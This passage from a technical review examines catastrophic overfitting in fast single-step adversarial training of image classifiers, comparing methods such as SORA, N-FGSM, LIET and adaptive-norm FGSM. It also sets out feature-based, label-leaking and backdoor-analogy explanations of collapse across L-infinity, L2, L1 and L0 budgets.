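The fraction in the denominator is the slope after the small step divided by the slope before it. In the earlier one-pixel example, where moving the pixel by d changes the loss by d − 8d², the slope is 1 at the original image and 0.68 after a step of 0.02. The formula gives 0.02/0.32 = 0.0625, which is the value of d where the loss peaks. If the slope has not fallen, SORA uses its maximum step of 2ε.

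The second gradient, g′, adds almost no computation because SORA takes it from the backward pass that updates the weights, as free training does. That pass comes after the attack on the batch, so SORA adds the slope ratio to a running average and uses the average to set the step size for the next batch. This assumes that one update changes the network only slightly and that different batches behave alike. The estimate is also rough because the formula keeps α₀ at 0.02 although the actual step sizes vary.

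For each pixel value, SORA draws the step size at random between 0 and α*. It starts from random noise within the budget and, like N-FGSM, does not clip the result back into the budget.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its maximum for nearly the whole run, so the adaptive rule hardly mattered. It mattered much more on PathMNIST, a dataset of tissue images on which many fast methods fail. The table gives results at 8/255 with a PreAct ResNet-18:

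| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SORA used the same settings throughout, and each competitor used the single best configuration from earlier work. This setup favours methods that need no tuning, but Teymourian's group also searched for better settings and found none that let a competitor do well on both PathMNIST and standard datasets such as CIFAR-10.

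The ablation on PathMNIST supports the choice of step size more than the claim about variety. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 45.56% for the full method, 45.35% without the random sampling of steps, and 17.23% without the estimated step size.

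## Data features and label information as causes of collapse, 2022 to 2026

N-FGSM and AAER kept networks robust on CIFAR-10 but left them with almost no robustness on PathMNIST, so the training images must affect whether a single-step method works. From 2022, several groups looked for the cause of collapse in what a network can learn from the images or from the perturbations that training adds to them. They wanted to explain what a network gains from such a curved loss.

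### Adding a pattern to the images

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tried to cause a collapse deliberately, at budgets where training normally stays robust. They added a pattern to every CIFAR-10 image x, depending on its class y:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Every value in the pattern v(y) is +1 or −1, and β sets its strength, so at β = 8/255 the pattern moves each pixel value by 8 levels. Each of the ten classes has its own pattern, a coarse wave across the image, so a network could classify the images from the patterns alone.

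How well such a network resists attacks depends on β. In a simplified case with two classes, the pattern is a unit vector u, which is multiplied by β, then added to images of one class and subtracted from images of the other. The classifier uses only the image's component along u. If this component lies between −γ and γ in the original images, it becomes at least β − γ for one class and at most −(β − γ) for the other. The classifier is then always correct if β is greater than γ, and it withstands any perturbation of Euclidean length less than β − γ. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, that limit is 0.5. At a budget of 0.6, a robust classifier must also use the original image.

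The group trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with FGSM at several budgets and pattern strengths. On unaltered images, training doesn't collapse at 4/255 or 6/255. With the patterns, the result at these two budgets depended on β:

- **Much weaker than the budget:** robust accuracy was about the same as on ordinary CIFAR-10.
- **Much stronger than the budget:** robust accuracy was high, because the pattern alone was enough.
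- **About as strong as the budget:** training collapsed, and accuracy under PGD-50-10 fell to zero.

At 2/255, no pattern caused a collapse. Random patterns also caused collapses, so the effect doesn't depend on the choice of waves. Collapses also occurred with a wider network and on four other image datasets. With perturbations measured by Euclidean length, the group induced a collapse at a budget of 1.5 but not at 1.

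### Why the network becomes non-linear

To find out which information the networks used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained them at a budget of 6/255 on images containing patterns of strength 8/255. They then tested the networks on images with the correct class's pattern, no pattern, or another class's pattern.

An ordinarily trained network was almost perfect on images with the correct patterns, no better than chance on images without patterns, and almost always wrong on images with the wrong patterns, so it used only the patterns. A PGD-trained network did better than chance without patterns, better still with the correct ones and worse with the wrong ones, so it used both the patterns and the original images. The FGSM-trained network behaved like the PGD-trained one until it collapsed around epoch 8, when its accuracy on images with no pattern or the wrong pattern fell and it came to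 resemble the ordinarily trained network.

The group proposed that a network must become more non-linear to combine the two sources of information robustly. They constructed an artificial problem to prove that this can be necessary. One input value separates two classes, but by such a small margin that a slight perturbation changes the answer. The remaining inputs are zeros and ones, and near the boundary, the correct class depends on whether the number of ones in a certain subset is odd or even. A small perturbation cannot turn a 0 into a 1, so this odd-or-even feature is robust, but no linear classifier can use it. The proof does not show that photographs pose such a problem.

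A control experiment on CIFAR-10 removed each image's component along the ten patterns before adding its class's pattern, which makes γ zero. Training then didn't collapse at any tested combination of strength and budget, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD. This supports the explanation, although the removal also deletes some of the images' coarse content and so may have changed the task in other ways.

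They explain an induced collapse in three steps. First, curvature rises as the network learns to combine the pattern with harder features of the image. Second, under FGSM training, curvature keeps growing until the one-step attack fails. Third, training no longer penalises the network for relying on the pattern alone, and it loses the harder features. To support the third step, they trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal features to recognise ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The classifiers' accuracy rose throughout PGD training, but under FGSM it rose only until the collapse and then declined.

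### From induced collapses to ordinary ones

The experiment shows that changing the data alone can cause a collapse, since the network, the attack and the budget stayed the same. It can't show that ordinary collapses have the same cause, because the patterns match the labels perfectly and probably nothing in real photographs does.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave several reasons to think the explanation carries over. On unaltered CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature followed the same course as in the induced collapses. GradAlign and N-FGSM prevented induced collapses too, although some pattern strengths required stronger settings. The group also removed the finest detail from ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a low-pass filter, which made no use of added patterns:

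| Training method | Robust accuracy, original images | Robust accuracy, filtered images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| PGD-10, 8/255 | 50.6% | 49.7% |
| FGSM, 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-10, 16/255 | 29.2% | 28.4% |

Filtering out fine detail prevented an ordinary collapse at 8/255, so image content matters there as well. However, the injected patterns were coarse, and no amount of filtering helped at 16/255. If features cause ordinary collapses, the kind of feature is not always the same.

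Networks that collapse on ordinary images usually fail even under a short PGD attack, but networks whose collapse was induced by adding patterns to ImageNet-100 withstood PGD and failed only under AutoAttack. The group's conclusion that features are probably the main cause of collapse in general is therefore plausible but goes beyond what the experiments show.

### Self-fitting

A second explanation is that the network learns to infer the label from the perturbation, as Kurakin's group proposed for label leaking in 2016. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also happens during catastrophic overfitting. They call it self-fitting because the label information comes from the network's own gradients.

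In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and measured how often the network predicted that label. Chance is 10%, and a working attack should lower the rate because it moves the image away from the label used to compute it. After collapse, the rate reached about 40% for the network trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and over 90% for the one trained at 16/255. At the larger budget, the network would usually classify a photograph of a dog as a truck if the perturbation had been computed for "truck".

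The group also looked for the part of the network responsible. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has 64 channels, each the output of one filter. After collapse, a few channels varied much more than before, and many others barely responded. Removing the most variable channel cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% and changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. In a network that had not collapsed, removing the most variable channel lowered FGSM accuracy by 2.6 points.

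This resembles the Laplace-like filter that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in their four-filter network, but in a network of ordinary size. Setting the channel's weights to zero and resuming training restored robustness to PGD for some epochs before training collapsed again. The network therefore relied heavily on this channel to recognise FGSM images, but could learn another way to recognise them with further training.

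He and colleagues started the attack's single step from a PGD-7 perturbation at 16/255, and training still collapsed. They concluded that a better starting point cannot prevent collapse unless training also includes some form of regularisation. N-FGSM is a possible counterexample, because it prevents collapse at that budget with only noise. The disagreement is partly about terms, since de Jorge's group regarded noise as a kind of regulariser. He and colleagues also turned off weight decay to make collapse easier to reproduce, so the collapses might have been less severe with weight decay on.

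### Removing label information

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) extends this idea from single images to groups. It reports that after a collapse, the label information in some images' perturbations can transfer to other images. A perturbation computed for one image would then push a different image towards the first image's label. This transfer increased sharply at the collapse, consistently across random seeds.

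The paper's training method, Label Information Elimination Training (LIET), aims to remove label information from perturbations before the network can rely on it. It uses a plain grey image as well as the training images. A grey image shows no object, so a perturbation computed on it for the label "cat" would depend only on the network and the label. This perturbation can be used to estimate the part of other perturbations that could work on any image, which is the part that training should remove.

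### Collapse as a weak backdoor

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compared collapse to two kinds of data tampering. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small mark, or trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one class. The trained network predicts that class whenever the trigger is present and otherwise works normally. Unlearnable data has perturbations on every image but keeps the correct labels, so a network learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images. They regard collapse as a weak form of unlearnable data in which the triggers come from the network's own attack.

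They first looked for separate pathways, one for the image and one for the perturbation. Using FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, they compared the signed gradients for different classes. These were clearly distinct in a stable network. After collapse, the distance between classes fell to zero, which the group attributed to a new pathway that dominated the gradient. The network still classified 80.80% of clean images correctly, so the image pathway also survived.

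The overlap between classes is weak evidence for this account, because it would also occur if the gradients had become noisy, as the geometric explanations predict. It also seems to conflict with the idea that each class has its own trigger. Zhao and colleagues replied that the triggers make up only a small part of the perturbations, at least in networks trained with FGSM-MEP.

One study tested for class-specific triggers by keeping a running average of the signed gradients for each class and adding a loss term that penalized similarity between each perturbation and its class average. FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP both collapsed without this term but not with it, and their final accuracy under AutoAttack with the term was 14.76% and 22.19%, respectively. The same pattern held on CIFAR-100. These results fit a shared trigger, but the term also makes perturbations more varied, which might prevent collapse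 for other reasons. In a separate comparison, perturbations within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, the reverse of what shared triggers would suggest.

### Repairing a collapsed network

If a collapse resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors should help. Zhao and colleagues let training collapse, trained the network for one epoch on clean images, and then returned to single-step training. They repeated each repair three times at 16/255:

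| What the repair changed | FGSM-RS, stable runs | FGSM-RS, AutoAttack | FGSM-MEP, stable runs | FGSM-MEP, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 3 of 3 | 15.11% | 3 of 3 | 20.15% |
| First layers only | 0 of 3 | 0.00% | 1 of 3 | 20.75% |
| First layers reset and frozen, rest retrained | 3 of 3 | 15.22% | 1 of 3 | 20.78% |
| First layers reset, all layers retrained | 3 of 3 | 15.28% | 3 of 3 | 21.04% |
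| As above, with a limit on weight changes | 3 of 3 | 14.93% | 3 of 3 | 18.50% |

The AutoAttack columns show results for the final network, and where only one run was stable, the figure presumably comes from that run. The group warns that collapse tends to return after such repairs, but 23 of these 30 runs stayed stable. Retraining only the first layers was the least reliable repair, which suggests that the problem is not confined to the first layer, where He's group had found it.

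A repair has to wait for the collapse, so Zhao and colleagues also looked for something they could control throughout training. Collapsed networks had a few weights far larger than the rest of their layer. The group's penalty on these outliers, summed over all weights w in the convolutional layers, is

$$\sum_{l}\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar{w}_l|}{\bar{w}_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar{w}_l|$$

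where W_l is the set of weights in layer l, w̄_l is the average absolute value of those weights, η is 10 and α is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the average is 0.02. A weight of 0.05 then adds about 0.000006 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.30 adds about 15. Ordinary weights can therefore change almost freely.

At 16/255, the penalty prevented collapse in all three runs with each method. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.70% for FGSM-RS and 22.21% for FGSM-MEP. An ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping large weights helped, but not reliably.

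The comparison with other methods is less conclusive. NuAT was stable in the same tests and reached 18.06%, while GradAlign collapsed in all three runs. Earlier studies found nearly the opposite for both methods at this budget, so the ranking probably depends on the training settings.

The group also applied the penalty to unlearnable data, which is a better test of their analogy. They trained networks without adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 images, with the same hidden perturbation added to every image in a class. With perturbations of 6/255, ordinary training reached 10.05% accuracy on clean images, and the penalty raised this to 86.48%. At 8/255, the penalty reached only 46.57%, compared with 86.32% for adversarial training. The penalty therefore helps with both problems when the hidden perturbations are small, which is consistent with the group's view of collapse as a weak case.

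### Losing features that classes share

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, measured what networks lose when their robustness declines. Some features help identify more than one class, as wheels do for cars and trucks. To estimate how much a network uses such features, they examined its last layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. For each class, they averaged every feature's contribution to the class score over adversarial examples of that class, which gave one vector per class. They then added up the positive cosines between the vectors for every pair of classes. With ten classes and each pair counted twice, the maximum is 90.

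In multi-step training at 8/255, the score was 25.6 when the network was most robust and 9.0 at the end, after robust overfitting. In single-step training, it fell to 2.1 after collapse. Wei and colleagues attribute the slow decline in multi-step training to the labels. A wheel in a picture of a car raises the network's output for "truck" as well as "car", so once the training loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on wheels.

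They also regard the loss of shared features as a mechanism of catastrophic overfitting, but their measurement shows only that the two occur together. Their explanation depends on slow pressure from the training loss, which doesn't explain why robustness disappears within an epoch. The score is also computed on adversarial examples, and a collapsed network misclassifies almost all of these, so a fall is expected. The loss of shared features is nevertheless consistent with the induced collapses, where the network lost the harder features of the images and kept the simple pattern.

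### Where the accounts differ from the geometric ones

According to the geometric accounts, a collapsed network's loss is so curved that a single step misses its maximum, but these accounts don't predict which images should cause this. The feature account does, and the pattern and filtering experiments tested its prediction directly and supported it at small and moderate perturbation budgets.

The label and geometric accounts differ on what FGSM perturbations contain after a collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez et al. describe these perturbations as meaningless, because they no longer lined up with the added patterns and shifted towards fine detail. He et al. found that the perturbations still identified the label. Both can be right, since a perturbation can encode a class without resembling it. The random-label result is hard to explain if the perturbations are just noise, but it doesn't rule out the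 geometric account. If the loss for any given label first rises along the FGSM direction and then falls below its starting value, a full step makes that label more likely. Lin et al. found the same reversal for correct labels in abnormal adversarial examples.

The timing suggests that the change in curvature comes before self-fitting. In He and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the random labels rose gradually after the collapse had begun. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found that FGSM stopped working before the decision boundary became distorted. The one-step attack may therefore fail first, and the network may then learn to use its perturbations as labels. If so, self-fitting would explain why collapsed networks rarely recover, but not why they collapse.

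He et al. argue that a penalty should compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point, because the FGSM point already contains the label code. They report that aligning the gradient at the FGSM point did not prevent collapse. However, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that the FGSM point worked about as well as a random one, and CURE, which also uses the FGSM point, prevented collapse in their tests. The results might differ because the later experiment used no weight decay or trained for longer.

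One could test the trigger account directly by extracting the triggers from a collapsed network and adding them to the training images of a new one, as Ortiz-Jimenez's group did with wave patterns. If the account is right, the new network should collapse at a perturbation budget where it otherwise would not. Zhao and colleagues list this test as future work.

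## Collapse beyond single-step L-infinity image training, 2020 to 2025

Explanations of catastrophic overfitting come mostly from networks trained with FGSM or FGSM-RS on small images under an L-infinity budget. Networks have also collapsed when trained with multi-step attacks, on larger images, or under other measures of perturbation size. These cases help distinguish between the explanations, some of which apply only to single-step attacks or to attacks that use the sign of the gradient.

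### Free training and two-step PGD

Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran free training and PGD-2 alongside the single-step methods, without early stopping. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10 ± 0.56% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 0.00 ± 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 45.90 ± 0.98% | 0.00 ± 0.00% | 43.16 ± 12.3% | 18.50 ± 0.00% |
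| PGD-2 | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 14.30 ± 13.34% |
| PGD-10 | 50.04 ± 0.79% | 33.24 ± 0.52% | 52.08 ± 0.49% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

Free training, which like FGSM takes one full-sized step per weight update, lost all its robustness on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. At the same budget, the standard deviation of PGD-2's robust accuracy was larger than its mean, so some runs must have stayed fairly robust while others collapsed. On SVHN at 12/255, adding GradAlign to PGD-2 raised robust accuracy to 31.26% and almost removed the variation between seeds.

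Free training failed in a different way on SVHN. At 12/255, all five networks assigned every image to the same class, giving 18.50% test accuracy with or without an attack. This is not catastrophic overfitting, because the networks do no better against the training attack than against PGD. At 8/255, the averages and standard deviations match those expected if one run in five had failed this way.

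Whether two attack steps are enough to prevent collapse at 8/255 seems to depend on the training settings. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one, two, four and eight steps in *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*. Only the one-step networks collapsed, after epoch 19 on CIFAR-10. But Qin's group, which developed the LLR penalty, had seen two-step PGD training collapse at this budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested that their cyclic learning rate had worked like early stopping, and noted that Qin's group had used a different rule for the attack's updates.

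Wang and colleagues used their result to design a mixture that needs less computation. Their method cycles through one epoch on clean images, one on one-step examples and one on multi-step examples. With two-step examples in the third epoch, it averages two backward passes per batch, the same as FGSM training.

On CIFAR-10, adding a random start to PGD-2 with steps of ε/2 lowered robust accuracy from 48.43% to 45.06%. Lengthening the steps to ε raised it to 48.07%, still below the accuracy without a random start.

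Starting from earlier perturbations, as ATTA does, does not guarantee stability either. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, Huang and colleagues count ATTA among the single-step methods that can collapse, and attribute collapse to steps that are too large. ATTA stayed robust in their main runs at 8/255, but each of its steps relies on one gradient. One-step DeepFool also relies on one gradient, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that it could also collapse.

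### ImageNet

Wong's group had trained its 12-hour ImageNet model at 2/255 and 4/255 without a collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same schedule and extended the comparison to 6/255. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, list a second set of ImageNet results, which they took from de Jorge and colleagues. Both sets used a ResNet-50 and PGD-50-10:

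| Runs | Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM | 42.1% | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| | FGSM-RS | 41.1% | 27.8% | 0.1% |
| | FGSM + GradAlign | 41.4% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| de Jorge and colleagues | FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| | FGSM-RS | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |

In the 2020 runs, gradient alignment declined gradually at 2/255 and 4/255, as it does under PGD training on CIFAR-10. At 6/255, the network trained with FGSM-RS lost alignment and PGD accuracy after about three epochs, while the one trained with plain FGSM stayed robust. This reversed the pattern on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where a random start usually raises the budget at which collapse occurs. In the later runs, plain FGSM collapsed and FGSM-RS did not.

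The different starting points may explain part of the disagreement. Mehouachi and Jabari report that the later networks started with weights from ordinary ImageNet training and then had 15 epochs of adversarial training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with other seeds because of the computation required, so chance is another possible explanation. The results show that single-step training can collapse on large images at 6/255, but not which method is safer.

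### Euclidean budgets

An L2 budget limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, with no separate limit on each pixel value. If the loss is linear, the attacker's best perturbation is the gradient scaled to length ε. Unlike FGSM's step, it changes each pixel value in proportion to its gradient.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020) adapted FGSM-RS to this budget in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*. They started from a random perturbation inside the budget, took a step of 1.5ε along the gradient, and shortened the result to ε if it was longer. They trained ResNet-50 networks for 150 epochs, with ε = 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 3.0 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into broader ones.

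One-step training took 2.9 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.1 for seven-step training, and 39.8 hours on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 127.5. Under PGD-20 with ten restarts, the one-step networks did better than the seven-step ones against small perturbations and worse against large ones, but remained far more robust than networks with ordinary training. Goodwin and colleagues tested the network from the epoch with the highest adversarial accuracy on validation images. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step network came from about halfway through training. A later collapse would not have affected the reported results, so the experiment shows that one-step L2 training can produce a robust network but not that the training is stable.

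Mehouachi and Jabari trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 with one-step L-infinity and L2 attacks and tested it with PGD-50. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network collapsed and the length of its gradient rose sharply. With an L2 budget of 32/255, its accuracy and gradient length stayed stable.

An FGSM perturbation at 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, nearly 14 times the L2 budget of 0.125. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the L2 budget would change each value by only 0.6 levels out of 255. The NeurIPS 2025 version of Mehouachi and Jabari's *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* limits the observation to small perturbations.

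Ortiz-Jimenez's group induced collapse under both norms by adding patterns to CIFAR-10, which allows a fairer comparison. L2 training collapsed at a budget of 1.5 but not at 1.0, while L-infinity training collapsed at 4/255, where an FGSM perturbation has a Euclidean length of only 0.87. L2 training therefore seems less prone to collapse at the same Euclidean length.

### Between L2 and L-infinity

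Mehouachi and Jabari looked for a compromise in the Lp norms, which fill the range between the two. The Lp norm of a perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and as p grows it approaches the largest single change. They assumed that the loss is convex inside the budget, meaning that it curves upwards, so its maximum lies on the edge. At that maximum the gradient must point straight out of the budget, because otherwise sliding along the edge would raise the loss further. This condition gives

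$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}(g^*)\cdot\left(\frac{|g^*|}{\|g^*\|_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad g^*=\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta^*),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

with the operations applied to each pixel value separately. The unknown δ* appears on both sides, since the gradient on the right depends on it. Such an equation is called a fixed-point problem, and one way to solve it is to guess δ, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. Starting from zero and doing this once gives a one-step attack, which they call lp-FGSM.

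For a gradient of (0.9, 0.1), this attack moves the two pixel values by:

| p | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99ε | 0.11ε |
| 4 | 0.99ε | 0.47ε |
| 32 | 1.00ε | 0.93ε |
| ∞ (FGSM) | ε | ε |

Lowering p reduces the movement of values with small gradients, a gentler version of what ZeroGrad does by leaving them out of the step.

Under an L2 budget, repeating the calculation converges if 2ε times the curvature is less than the length of the gradient. If the gradient has the same direction at the image and at the end of the first step, that step already gives the solution. Mehouachi and Jabari use this to explain why GradAlign helps.

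The convexity assumption is less secure. Networks that were still robust after ten epochs of lp-FGSM training had upward-curving loss surfaces. But in the collapsed network that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined, the loss peaked inside the perturbation budget. The theory therefore describes the networks that single-step training is meant to produce, but not collapsed ones.

### Concentrated gradients

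Fixed values of p did not solve the problem. At ε = 8/255, p = 2 and p = 4 gave stable training but only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD-50. With p of 32 or more, models were more robust at first but then collapsed. The threshold for collapse was between 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10, at most 16 on CIFAR-100, and higher on SVHN.

Mehouachi and Jabari proposed that collapse happens when a few pixel values hold most of the gradient and the attack nevertheless moves all of them equally. They measure this with a version of the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how many places an electron is spread over:

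$$\mathrm{PR}_1=\left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2,\qquad \cos\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length, d is the number of pixel values and θ is the angle between the gradient and FGSM's step. PR₁ is roughly the number of pixel values that contribute substantially to the gradient. If all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient are equal in size, PR₁ is 3,072 and θ is zero. If 300 entries are equal in size and the rest are almost zero, PR₁ is about 300, cos θ is about 0.31 and θ is about 72 degrees.

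PR₁ dropped sharply when an FGSM-trained network collapsed, but robustness fell at the same time, so the drop does not show which came first. Gradient concentration cannot make FGSM fail by itself, because FGSM is exact for a linear loss however unevenly the gradient is spread. Concentration can matter only when the loss also curves, so this explanation supplements the one based on local linearity.

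Another lemma states that adding random noise to a gradient makes it less concentrated if the noise is large compared with enough of the gradient's small entries. The pair suggest this is one reason noise prevents collapse. However, FGSM-RS and N-FGSM add noise to the image instead, and its effect on the gradient depends on the network.

### Adapting the norm during training

The adaptive method chooses p separately for each image in a batch:

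1. Compute the gradient and the angle θ between it and FGSM's step.
2. Set a target angle of (1 − β)θ, where β is a small number, usually between 0.01 and 0.1.
3. Find the q that brings the attack to about that angle, and convert it to p.
4. Take one lp-FGSM step and train on the result.

For step 3, a first-order approximation gives

$$q = 1+\frac{\cos\big((1-\beta)\theta\big)/\cos\theta-1}{\Delta H}$$

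where ΔH, the entropy gap, is another measure of how unevenly the gradient is spread. It compares the average of −log ρ over all pixel values with the same average weighted by ρ, where ρ is each value's share of the total absolute gradient. For the gradient (0.9, 0.1), θ is 38.7 degrees and ΔH is 0.88. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 34.8 degrees, q is 1.059 and p is about 18. The second pixel then moves by 0.87ε instead of ε. With β = 0.01, p is about 164 and the attack is almost the same as FGSM.

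These calculations add about 2% to the computation required for FGSM training. Mehouachi and Jabari saw no collapse on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 in runs of 200 epochs, although robustness declined slowly through robust overfitting. On ImageNet the method reached 28.35% at 4/255 and 19.79% at 6/255, compared with 26.28% and 17.12% for N-FGSM. Plain FGSM had reached 20.6% at 6/255 in the 2020 runs, so the ranking depends on the experimental set-up.

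The method works without noise, but its best reported CIFAR-10 result, 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, required a noisy start and an extra consistency term in the loss. The pair also used β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the method still needs some tuning.

Lowering p also shortens the perturbation. The longest perturbation in an Lp budget has a Euclidean length of

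$$\varepsilon\, d^{\,1/2-1/p}$$

compared with ε√d for FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is equivalent to moving every value by at most 6.2/255 when p = 32, 4.8/255 when p = 16 and 1.1/255 when p = 4. A shorter FGSM step can also prevent collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed with 7/255. The tests with fixed p therefore change the direction and the length of the attack together, and cannot show that the direction is what matters.

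### L1 budgets

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values. If the loss is linear, the best attack changes the values with the largest gradients as far as possible and leaves the rest alone. With a budget of 24 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack could use the whole budget on as few as 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

*Mind the box* (2021) reported a collapse in training with a ten-step attack, SLIDE, which updates a fixed share of the pixel values at each step, here 1%. The trained network resisted SLIDE on test images but had no robustness to a stronger attack, l1-APGD, with 100 steps. Training with ten steps of l1-APGD did not lead to collapse. l1-APGD adjusts the number of values it changes for each image, and the paper's hypothesis is that this variety, together with a better search for the maximum loss, protects the network.

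*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) describes earlier work with a similar diagnosis for fast L1 training, that networks overfit to sparse perturbations. That earlier work's remedy, Fast-EG-l1, builds the training perturbation from the whole gradient instead of a few of its entries.

### L0 budgets

An L0 budget limits the number of pixels an attacker may change, but not the size of each change within the valid range. Zhong and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with sparse-PGD, a gradient-based attack that chooses both the pixels and their new values. They tested the networks with a sparse version of AutoAttack at a budget of 20 pixels. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with 20 attack steps and 0.0% after training with one.

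The failure looks different from the sudden collapse under L-infinity. Accuracy on clean images fluctuated sharply throughout training, and random starts did not help. The networks were also more accurate on training images with the one-step perturbation than on clean ones.

To test whether perturbation size was to blame, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations, much as Kim's group had done under L-infinity. One network classified 77.5% of the clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.1% at a fifth of the perturbation and rose to 90.4% at full size, while the strong attack reduced it to zero. At every scale, the one-step perturbation did far less damage than the strong attack, which changed very different pixels. They concluded that the one-step attack changes the wrong pixels, which rescaling cannot correct. GradAlign, ATTA and adaptive step sizes were ineffective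 or insufficient in their tests.

More attack steps did not reliably prevent the collapse. The 20-step training that avoided collapse stopped attacking each image as soon as the network misclassified it. Without this early stopping, 20-step training with a budget of 40 pixels also collapsed.

Zhong and colleagues blame the shape of the training loss as a function of the weights. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂, they bound the change in the weight gradient by

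$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+L_{\theta x}\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4L_\theta$$

where the L terms are constants that describe how smooth the network is. The last two terms need not vanish when the weights are almost equal, so a tiny update can change the gradient abruptly. The middle term can be much larger under L0, because the worst perturbation can jump to a different set of pixels. At the budgets they list for CIFAR-10, two perturbations can be at most about 27 apart in Euclidean distance under L0, 7 under L1, 3.5 under L-infinity and 1 under L2.

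An upper bound shows that abrupt changes are possible, but not that they happen. The group also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights and found it higher under L0 than under the other norms, even when the L0 budget was one pixel. But the L-infinity and L1 networks were trained with GradAlign and Fast-EG-l1, which prevent collapse, so they may have been unusually smooth.

Their remedy smooths the loss. It replaces fixed labels with softer ones based on the network's own predictions, and mixes the loss on clean images with the loss on adversarial ones. On one-step training, the results were:

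| One-step training method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | 0.0% |
| + noise as in N-FGSM | 0.3% |
| + mixed loss | 2.6% |
| + soft labels from past predictions | 29.3% |
| Mixed loss, soft labels and noise | 63.0% |

The full method took 50 minutes. The same combination with 20 steps took 5 hours and 22 minutes and reached 65.5%.

### What the settings have in common

In every setting that collapsed, the training attack kept missing damaging perturbations that the budget allowed, and a stronger attack found them. The training attack missed them under L-infinity because the loss curved along the attack's path, under L1 because it changed too few values, and under L0 because it changed the wrong pixels.

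Collapse does not require a single gradient step, because it also occurred with ten-step SLIDE and 20-step sparse-PGD. Ortiz-Jimenez's group induced a collapse under L2, where the attack does not need signs, so the sign function is not a necessary cause, contrary to what Golgooni's account of unstable signs might suggest. A fixed perturbation size, which Kim's group blamed, does not explain the L0 results.

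The label explanation is still consistent with the L0 runs, where accuracy was higher on perturbed images than on clean ones, as one would expect if the perturbation gave away the label. The random-label test that He's group used under L-infinity could check this.

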